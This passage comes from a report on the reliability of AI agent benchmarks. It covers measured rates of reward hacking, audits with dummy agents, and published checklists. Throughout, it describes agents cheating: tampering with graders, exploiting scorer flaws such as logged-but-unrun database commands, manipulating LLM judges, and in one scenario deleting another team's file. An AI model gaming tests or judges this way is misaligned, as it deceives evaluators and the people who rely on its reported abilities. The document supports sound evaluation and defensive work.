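Review methods differ too. In Dreadnode's study, a language model read every transcript, and a program searched them for suspicious patterns. The language model then reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. AISI estimated its rates with an automated monitor and treats them as lower bounds. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting cheating on programming tasks and found that an LLM judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, while extra hidden tests added very little.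 A language model may therefore be enough for clear cases, but it is ambiguous whether an agent is cheating when it searches the web and nobody has forbidden it.

Asking models about their cheating is a poor substitute for reading transcripts. AISI's models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often showed no sign of it.

No study has varied all these conditions one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributes to the gap between 0.3% and 37.1%. Dreadnode isolated the effect of instructions by running the same models on the same tasks with two different warnings. The severe warning, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of attempted cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more when the instructions forbade it.

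### Rates for the newest models

The evidence from late 2026 is more encouraging, at least for some developers. At the start of December, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a reward hacking benchmark on which 20 models attempted ordinary tasks. Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

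| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Leaderboards are still at risk despite these good results, because a ranking depends on the differences between models. On a benchmark with an exploitable flaw, the differences in this table would favour the models that cheat most. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, an older comparison of 13 models, also found unequal rates, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model.

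Gray Swan's definition, however, covers more than score inflation. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is bad conduct, but it would not necessarily raise the agent's leaderboard score.

In *OWE-Bench* (November 2026), Cole, Dimakis and colleagues looked directly for the effect of such flaws on a ranking. They ran each of 14 models eight times on each of 26 long engineering tasks. Language models read all 2,912 runs, and people checked every finding that was counted. The human check removes false alarms but doesn't catch cases the language models missed. The researchers found attempts to exploit the benchmark in 38 runs (1.3%).

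Only eight of those attempts earned any credit. Cole and colleagues set those eight scores to zero, which lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points. The closest neighbours on the leaderboard are 0.4 points apart, so keeping the undeserved credit would not have changed any model's rank.

The benchmark's design partly explains this result. A separate verifier graded the work with its own clean copy of the checking code, and attempts to tamper with the grader never raised a score. Agents could search only a stored copy of the web. Before accepting a task, the developers also told agents to maximise their scores without doing the engineering, and sometimes gave them the verifier's source code.

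Both studies included Grok 4.7. It cheated in 50.9% of Gray Swan's runs, but on OWE-Bench no model's rate of attempted cheating exceeded 5.3%. Gray Swan and Cole's group used different tasks and definitions, so both figures may be right, but the gap means that a cheating rate measured on one benchmark cannot be used to correct the scores on another.

### When rankings hold although scores mislead

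Moritz Hardt, who co-developed the Ladder algorithm, has long studied why benchmarks work as well as they do. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and regards them as fundamentally broken but fixable. Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the usual complaints, including that competition encourages gaming and that test scores give a skewed picture of what models can do.

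The defence of benchmarks is that their rankings of models tend to stay the same across datasets. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that dominated research on image recognition in the 2010s. According to Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, models that did better on ImageNet also tended to do better on other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material designed to match ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Accuracy figures, by contrast, change even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that the useful scientific product of a benchmark is its ranking of models.

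Rankings of language models have been less consistent. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) note that benchmarks rank these models in contradictory ways, even when the benchmarks are meant to test similar skills. They attribute much of the disagreement to the fact that some developers have trained their models on material close to a given test and others have not. The rankings agree more when every model gets the same training for a test before being scored on it.

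Together, these results suggest that misleading scores can still rank systems correctly when the error affects all entries alike. The natural language inference results in the second section fit this pattern, because leaving out the questions that a blind classifier got right lowered three leading models' scores by similar amounts without changing their order. The Frontier Science comparison also fits, because both models copied at similar rates.

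OWE-Bench allows a larger test, because Cole and colleagues scored the same work on both example cases that the agents could see and hidden cases. Scores were 18 points higher on the visible cases, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean the same order. The visible scores therefore overstated performance on new cases but were still a good guide to which model was better.

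The main exception was Gemini 4 Argon, whose visible score exceeded its hidden score by 35 points, about twice the typical gap for the others. On the visible cases it would have ranked fifth instead of eighth. On two design tasks, it ranked first on the visible parts but seventh and eighth on the hidden parts. Most of the gap came from solutions that fitted the examples too closely, and very little came from exploits. This suggests that overfitting can distort a ranking more than cheating does on a well-protected benchmark.

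The puzzle benchmark fails Hardt's condition because gpt-oss-120b exploited the checker far more readily than the other models did. An ImageNet classifier could only return a label for a photograph, but an agent with a command line can look for the answer or alter the test, and models differ in how often they try. Giving models equal training before the test would even out their familiarity with the task, but it would not remove a flaw in the scorer or make every agent equally likely to exploit it.

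### Inflated scores, wrong orders and unusable benchmarks

Disputes about exploits often conflate the conclusions that a score is too high, that the order is wrong, and that the benchmark is useless. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* makes a related distinction between reading a score as a direction and reading it as an absolute level. Problems arise when a score produced for one purpose is used for the other.

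Showing that a score is inflated takes the least evidence, since one run with undeserved credit is enough unless a wrongly rejected success offsets it. Dreadnode's pass rate of 41.5% clearly overstates how often the models solved Cybench's tasks by hacking. That makes it unsuitable for certifying how dangerous a model is, even if the order of the 22 models is right.

Showing that a leaderboard ranks systems in the wrong order requires a corrected score for each system. In Dreadnode's study, cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold and one model's not at all. Suppose one model passes 10 of the 23 tasks but solves only 2 of them honestly, while another solves 6 and never cheats. The first model outscores the second by 43% to 26%, but its score falls to 9% when only honest solutions count. But with so few tasks, each is worth more than 4 percentage points, so even a corrected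 ranking would be uncertain for models of similar ability.

A benchmark becomes unusable for ranking when its faults affect scores more than the differences between systems do, and nobody can separate the two effects afterwards. That would happen if most entrants used an exploit that passes every task, or if a leaderboard published scores without the records behind them. Where the records survive, evaluators can remove undeserved passes, as Cole and colleagues did. Internet access can also change what a benchmark tests. With open web search, Cybench partly tests how well an agent finds published solutions, but without internet access the same tasks may still test hacking, at least for models that have not memorised the answers.

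## A routine audit with dummy agents

Finding a benchmark's flaws before it is used to rank agents takes less work than correcting the scores afterwards. An evaluator needs only a few dummy entries and one entry of reference solutions. The evaluator writes down the score each entry should get on every task, runs all the entries through the official harness, and investigates every difference between the expected and actual scores.

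### The entries and their expected scores

| Entry | Flaw it detects | Acceptable score | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | Broken tasks, and scorers that reject correct work | A pass on every task | Repair or remove the task |
| Do-nothing agent | Tasks that pass without any work | Zero, except where inaction is right | Require evidence of the work, or report those tasks separately |
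| Constant answer | Lopsided answer keys, and judges that accept empty phrases | The share of the most common answer, or zero on open questions | Rebalance the key, or change the judge or its prompt |
| Random answers or actions | Answers that are easy to guess | Chance level | Add options, or ask for a more specific answer |
| Answer-listing agent | Text matching that ignores the rest of the response | Zero, except on tasks the do-nothing agent may pass | Grade one final answer in a fixed format |
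| Judge-directed text | Judges that confuse a response with their instructions | No more than the same response without the added text | Add checks by a program, or stop relying on that judge alone |
| Scorer-directed code | Tests, answers or results within the agent's reach | Zero | Move the scorer and the answers out of reach |

The reference solutions should run first, because a dummy's score of zero is uninformative if the scorer also rejects correct work. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a test suite that also includes an accepted alternative spelling of a required answer, which must pass, and an agent that states the right outputs without making the required changes, which must fail. Other tests check that verdicts stay the same when a result is scored twice or several results are scored in a different order, and that the scorer does not alter the state it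 grades.

A constant answer can expose weak tests as well as weak judges. KernelBench runs an agent's program on random inputs and compares its output with a reference program's, but Zhu and colleagues found tasks where the inputs hardly affect the correct output. One task is to compute the average of a softmax, a function that turns K numbers into K shares that add up to 1. That average is always 1/K, so a program that returns 1/K without reading its input would pass.

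The score of a random agent varies by chance, so the audit needs to allow some tolerance. On 200 questions with four options each, guessing earns 25% on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so a single score of 30% is within normal variation. Averaging 20 runs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.7 points, and an average of 30% would then indicate a real fault.

An auditor testing a judge should try several contentless phrases and a text written for the prompt in use, because judges differ in which empty phrases they accept and which layouts disrupt their scoring.

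Scorer-directed entries take the most skill, because someone has to read the scoring code first. The first ones can be harmless probes, such as code that tries to read the answer folder or leave a marker in a test file. If a probe succeeds, submissions have access to files they shouldn't, and the maintainers can block that access without waiting for a complete exploit.

### Repairs and repeat audits

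When an entry scores too high, the auditor needs to find out whether the fault lies in one task or in code that many tasks share. Either way, the auditor should rerun every entry after the repair, because a patch may leave another way past the scorer or, as happened on KernelBench, block honest solutions too. Maintainers should then give the benchmark a new version number and rescore the stored runs of real systems, since the old and new scores don't measure the same thing.

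Benchmarks can also break without anyone changing them. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld no longer worked because the websites had changed. They estimate that this lowered a leading agent's score by 28 points, the most that 13 broken tasks out of 46 could lower it. Running the reference solutions every month would have revealed the problem. Monthly runs would also help when the judge is a model that a company serves over the internet, because the company may update or withdraw it.

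### The two published checklists

Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in July 2025. It has 43 items: 20 on outcome validity, 10 on task validity and 13 on reporting. Wang and colleagues published the Agent-Eval Checklist alongside BenchJack in 2026. It has 30 yes-or-no questions in seven categories: isolation, the handling of agents' output, judges, scoring, evaluation logic, permissions, and adversarial tests before release.

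| Subject | Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Agent-Eval Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing and listing answers | Answers too complex to guess, and a scorer that withstands a list of all possible answers | No loose matching on short strings |
| Isolation | No access to the correct answers | Enforced limits on reading and writing wherever agent and scorer share an environment |
| Judges | Evidence of accuracy, consistency and agreement with people | Clear markers around the response, structured verdicts and cross-checks by rules |
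| Do-nothing agent | Report its score | Run it on every task and treat any score above zero as a flaw |
| Attacks | No exploitable vulnerabilities in the implementation | Review the scoring code as an attacker would, then attack the whole evaluation |

The older checklist is broader. It covers scorers that reject correct work, and it recommends an automatic solver that completes every task. The newer one is a security review, and most of its questions are about agents getting credit they have not earned.

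They also differ on the do-nothing agent. The older one checks whether a benchmark "Reports results of trivial agents", in the wording of UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*. τ-bench could satisfy this by adding the do-nothing agent's 38% to its airline table, without changing anything else. Under the newer rule, every refusal task in τ-bench would count as faulty, although leaving the database unchanged is part of the correct response to those tasks. It is more useful to list such tasks before the run, report their results separately and treat the do-nothing agent's passes on any other task as flaws.

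Nine of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed did not meet even the milder standard, because they reported no result for a trivial agent. The researchers gave the tenth, GAIA, credit for including the results of a search engine.

The best evidence that a checklist helps comes from CVE-Bench, where agents attack web applications with known security flaws. In one type of attack, the agent makes the database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The scorer checked the database's log for the pause command, but a logged command has not necessarily run. Agents could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, which inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points. In another type, the agent had to make the application contact a forbidden server, but it could pass by contacting the server itself. Success rates fell by 10 points after the developers blocked this. Zhu and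 colleagues put the total reduction at 33 points, less than the sum of the two, perhaps because some runs benefited from both scoring flaws.

A do-nothing agent would not have exposed either fault, because both appear only when an agent acts. The second came to light during trial runs for the item on automatic solvers, when the developers became suspicious of how consistently agents passed.

However, filling in a checklist is no substitute for attacking the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues recorded no exploitable vulnerabilities in SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench or OSWorld, but less than a year later BenchJack passed 99–100% of the tasks on all three. The newer checklist also recommends putting clear markers around the response in a judge's prompt, but these did not reduce attacks in Li and colleagues' tests.

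The Berkeley group's April 2026 list, as summarised by weihaoqu in *How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks*, is closer to a working procedure. It names four agents to run before publication: one that takes no action, one that acts at random, one that tries to manipulate the judge and one that tampers with the environment. According to the summary, any score above zero from any of them is a bug. That is too strict for the random agent on multiple-choice questions, where guessing should score at about chance.

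### Benchmarks that already run both checks

Terminal-Bench automatically checks every new task with an empty run and a reference run. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for reviewers of such tasks, explains that the tests must fail when there is no solution and that the reference run shows the task can be solved. According to Quesma's *The Anatomy of a Harbor Task*, reference solutions are optional in Harbor, the software behind Terminal-Bench, but public benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench require them. Harbor's documentation also tells new users to run the reference solutions of Terminal-Bench 2.0 to confirm that they have installed everything correctly.

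*Anchor* (2026) reports both results for 300 tasks in Odoo, a program for running a business. The reference solutions passed all 300, and the untouched starting state passed none. Some tasks require the agent to buy goods as cheaply as possible, and the agent can type any price into the purchase order. The scorer therefore calculates the cost from the vendors' actual offers instead of the typed price. The developers also looked for runs with a perfect score that had supposedly spent less than the optimal solution, which would suggest cheating or a faulty optimum. They found none.

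Developers disagree about whether empty runs are worthwhile. *MLOps-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning engineering, omits them on the grounds that real agents do not fail this way. Instead, each task comes with a plausible but faulty solution, and the developers accept the task only if its tests reject that solution for the intended reason and accept the reference solution. This checks whether the scorer rejects nearly correct work, which an empty run cannot check. A benchmark should use both checks, because an empty run takes almost no effort and catches faults that a nearly correct solution may not reveal, such as a scorer that treats a missing file as a success.

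Nor do both checks together make a benchmark secure. Neither would have exposed the flaw that let BenchJack pass every Terminal-Bench task.

### An empty migration that beat a working agent

Passing or failing single tasks is only part of the matter, because many leaderboards rank systems by an average of partial scores. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, propose a minimum condition for such a metric, which they call the degenerate-agent check. Let f be the metric. It may serve as a headline figure only if

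f(null) + ε ≤ f(reference), with ε > 0

Here "null" is an agent that produces nothing and "reference" is one that does the work. A metric that fails the check is also unsuitable for tuning prompts or training an agent, because both would favour doing nothing.

The group adopted the rule after discovering that an empty translation could get full marks on one of its own metrics. The group had built an agent that translates database programs from Oracle's dialect to PostgreSQL's. The metric ran the original and the translation and scored how closely their printed outputs matched, from 0 to 1. Two empty outputs counted as identical and scored 1. Of the first 20 program units in the test set, 11 print nothing in Oracle, so an empty translation scored 1 on all 11.

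An invented example shows how a working agent can lose to this. Suppose that its translation stays silent on 8 of the 11 silent units and raises errors on the other 3, and that its output on the remaining 9 has an average similarity of 0.2 to Oracle's. If a blank scores 0 on those 9, the results are

f(null) = (11 × 1 + 9 × 0)/20 = 0.55

f(agent) = (8 × 1 + 9 × 0.2)/20 = 0.49

The agent has done some of the work but loses by 6 points. On the 9 units that print something, it would win 0.2 to 0. But dropping the units that print nothing would leave them untested, so a better scorer would check what they do to the database.

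A second metric counted the translations that PostgreSQL accepted without an error. PostgreSQL accepts the body of a function without checking whether the tables and functions it mentions exist, and Grynets and colleagues found that about 78% of the "ok" verdicts were uninformative for this reason. The agent had scored about 6 points lower than human translators on this metric, but among the informative verdicts the gap was 0.45 points, well within chance. An empty migration outscored the agent on every headline metric the group had published until then.

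The result of the check depends heavily on the choice of reference. τ-bench's reference solutions should score 100% on the airline tasks, 62 points above the do-nothing agent's 38%, so the metric passes easily against them. It fails if the reference is the GPT-4o agent that scored 35%. A working agent of ordinary strength is therefore the more demanding choice, but even then the check doesn't assess individual tasks, so it works best alongside the do-nothing run on every task.

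The formula requires only that ε be positive, so someone has to decide how large a margin is convincing. To compare two versions of an agent, Grynets and colleagues run each version at least five times and report "no result" unless the difference exceeds the ranges of both sets of runs plus a fixed tolerance. The same threshold would be a sensible minimum for ε. A deterministic scorer always gives the empty entry the same score, so that entry's range would be zero.

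### How much a run without passes proves

A dummy that passes nothing may still have missed a flaw, because the auditor tried it on only some of the tasks. Suppose that the scorer would wrongly pass it on a share f of all tasks, and that the auditor draws n of them at random. The chance of seeing no passes is

(1 − f)^n

If this chance is below 5%, the auditor can reject that value of f at the usual 95% level. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving gives the largest value that remains plausible:

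f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0.

| Tasks sampled, with no passes | Upper bound from 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| 50 | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

If a dummy agent passes none of 50 tasks, the auditor still cannot rule out that the scorer would accept it on one task in 17. That error rate is larger than the gap between many neighbouring entries on a leaderboard.

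The bound is useful when the audit covers only a sample of the possible tasks, for example because the benchmark generates new ones every month or contains too many to test. It also applies when the judge's verdicts vary randomly, since a judge that rejected a blank answer once may accept it the next time. If the task list is fixed and both the dummy and the scorer always behave the same way, a full run gives the exact rate and no interval is needed. *Anchor*'s zero out of 300 is exact for those tasks and implies a rate of at most about 1% on new tasks of the same kind.

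Tasks that share a template can make the upper bound much too low, because they tend to pass or fail together. If 500 tasks come from only 10 templates, the effective n may be close to 10, which puts the bound at about 26%. Similarly, asking a judge ten times about each of 50 tasks gives a better estimate for those 50, but n is still 50 when generalizing to new tasks.

Each bound also applies to only one dummy. An auditor who runs six dummies and wants 95% confidence that all six bounds hold together should use 4.8/n instead of 3/n. If a dummy passes a task and the maintainers repair the fault, the next sample should use new tasks, since the maintainers fitted the repair to the old ones.

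### What the audit misses

The audit's largest gap is that it can miss cases where a scorer rejects correct work, because a dummy never does correct work and a reference solution usually has exactly the form that the scorer expects. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* shows how many of these errors can go undetected. Two language models labelled 150 recorded failures, and two groups of people independently reviewed all 74 cases on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed.

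| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Wrong verdicts made up 15.3% of the failures, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. A reference run would probably have caught several of the broken tasks. One OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery, so no solution could have passed. The 16 rejections are harder to find this way. In one WebArena case, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the scorer still failed it. WorkArena had no wrong verdicts, which is encouraging, but it had only 24 failures, so the true rate could still be about 12%.

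These figures are shares of recorded failures, while the r in the first section's formula is the share of successes that a scorer rejects. Suppose an agent has a reported score of 40% and all its passes are genuine. If 10.7% of the other 60% were really successes, the agent completed 46.4% of its tasks. The scorer rejected 6.4 of those 46.4 points, so r is about 14%. An auditor who lowered the score for undeserved passes but ignored wrongly rejected successes could make the score less accurate.

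Faults in the testing equipment can also look like failures. In one run by Grynets and colleagues, a model provider became unreachable and the scorer counted 109 translations as bad. The team now marks such cases "inconclusive". Wang and colleagues warn against silently leaving crashed tasks out of the denominator, because an agent could then raise its score by crashing on hard tasks. Publishing the number of inconclusive tasks next to the score avoids both errors.

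A dummy agent also can't detect contaminated data, because it contains no model that could have memorised the answers. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge signs of memorisation in footnotes to their own SWE-bench Pro scores. Ganhotra also cites a study of two older coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, in which models did 32–62.5% better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar. The more similar problems may also be easier, so memorisation may not account for the whole gap.

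Dummy agents also miss partial shortcuts, which only an agent that does some of the work can exploit. Zhu and colleagues found that KernelBench's narrow range of test inputs overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points, yet a program that does nothing would fail most of its tasks. Shao and colleagues describe a subtler case from a Terminal-Bench task based on CoreWars, a game in which small programs fight for control of a simulated computer. The agent was supposed to write one robust fighter. The tests played 100 rounds against each opponent and preserved the fighter's memory between rounds, so the agent wrote a program that tries two stock strategies, counts which one wins and sticks with it. Some would call that good play, but the task's designers could prevent it by mixing the opponents and clearing the memory between rounds.

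Finding such cases requires examining the passes of real agents. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) applies four checks to recorded passes. It reruns the benchmark's scorer on the saved output, traces where the answer's values came from, compares the agent's own report with the result, and repeats the task five times. Only 19 of 84 passes (22.6%) on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, cleared all four checks, compared with 42.2% of 180 passes on Terminal-Bench.

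The other passes were not necessarily fraudulent. A legitimate pass still fails the first check if nobody can rerun the scorer offline, and it fails the last if the agent sometimes fails the same task. This instability was the main reason for rejection on Terminal-Bench. The results also include cases that no dummy agent would reveal, such as answers with no calculation behind them. The share of passing runs with these cases varied tenfold between models, so they could affect a ranking.

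Finally, the scorer-directed entries test only attacks that someone has already thought of, so a clean audit shows only that the benchmark withstood known attacks on the day of the audit.

### Cost and responsibility

Most of the audit takes little compute because the dummies don't call a language model. Abundant AI's guide sets targets of under two minutes for installing a task and under three for running its tests. At those limits, an empty run on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 takes at most about seven and a half hours of machine time, or 15 minutes with 32 tasks running at once. Reference runs take longer because they also run the solutions. For most benchmarks, an LLM judge adds one call per answer, so testing a few contentless phrases on 500 questions requires a few thousand short calls.

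Writing reference solutions and building attacks on the judge and the scorer take the most work, though task authors should write reference solutions anyway. Wang and colleagues automated their review because, they note, the effort of a manual one grows with every benchmark and every revision.

The work can be divided by how much effort each check takes. Task authors can run the empty and reference entries themselves, and the benchmark's software can repeat both automatically whenever anyone proposes a change. Somebody who did not write the scorer should then try to attack it, ideally with full access to the code and the strongest model available, because a weak attacker's failure is weak evidence that a stronger one would fail. For tasks that decide a ranking, people should also read the suspicious cases.

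Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* follows a similar sequence. It starts from 6,627 candidate tasks and keeps those that leading models solve in at most 6 of 18 attempts. The remaining tasks go through an automated audit and then a human one, with repeated rounds of repairs. The audits are essential because a task that rejects correct solutions looks just like a hard one, so selecting for difficulty raises the share of broken tasks.

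### Disclosure, test entries and audit trails

An auditor who finds a working exploit should report it privately to the maintainers before publishing it, as security researchers usually do with software flaws. A useful report includes the version and tasks affected, the record of a run, a suggested repair and a date after which the auditor intends to publish. Delaying publication lets maintainers search the stored runs of ranked systems for signs of the exploit before everyone knows what to hide. An indefinite delay would be worse than none, because people would keep trusting scores that the auditor knows are unreliable.

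Dummy entries belong on a private copy of the leaderboard if one exists. On a live leaderboard, the auditor should ask the maintainers first, and they should label the entry clearly and leave it out of the ranking. AlpacaEval's "adversarial" label for the null model is a reasonable precedent. Test entries on Chatbot Arena would take up volunteer voters' time, and repeated entries on a leaderboard with hidden answers would give the auditor information about those answers. The operators are better placed to run the test in both cases.

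An audit helps a leaderboard's readers only if its results accompany the scores. Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would describe how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests assume, what the developers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. It would also include a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

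Ganhotra's main example is OpenAI's treatment of SWE-bench. In February 2026 the company gave up SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July, after reviewers found that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks were broken. By then, the top score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Both times, OpenAI published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else could recalculate the scores without the broken tasks.

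The proposal concentrates on leaks and on tests that reject correct work. Dummy results would add evidence of tests that accept incorrect work, with little extra effort. The audit trail could list the score of each dummy and of the reference solutions, the benchmark version they ran on, the number of tasks sampled, and the tasks where doing nothing is correct. It should leave out details of working exploits until the maintainers have fixed them.

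Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test, against 68.5% for its predecessor, but did not disclose how it had built or checked the test. Outsiders cannot run a do-nothing agent on a benchmark they have never seen, so only the developer can supply the evidence.
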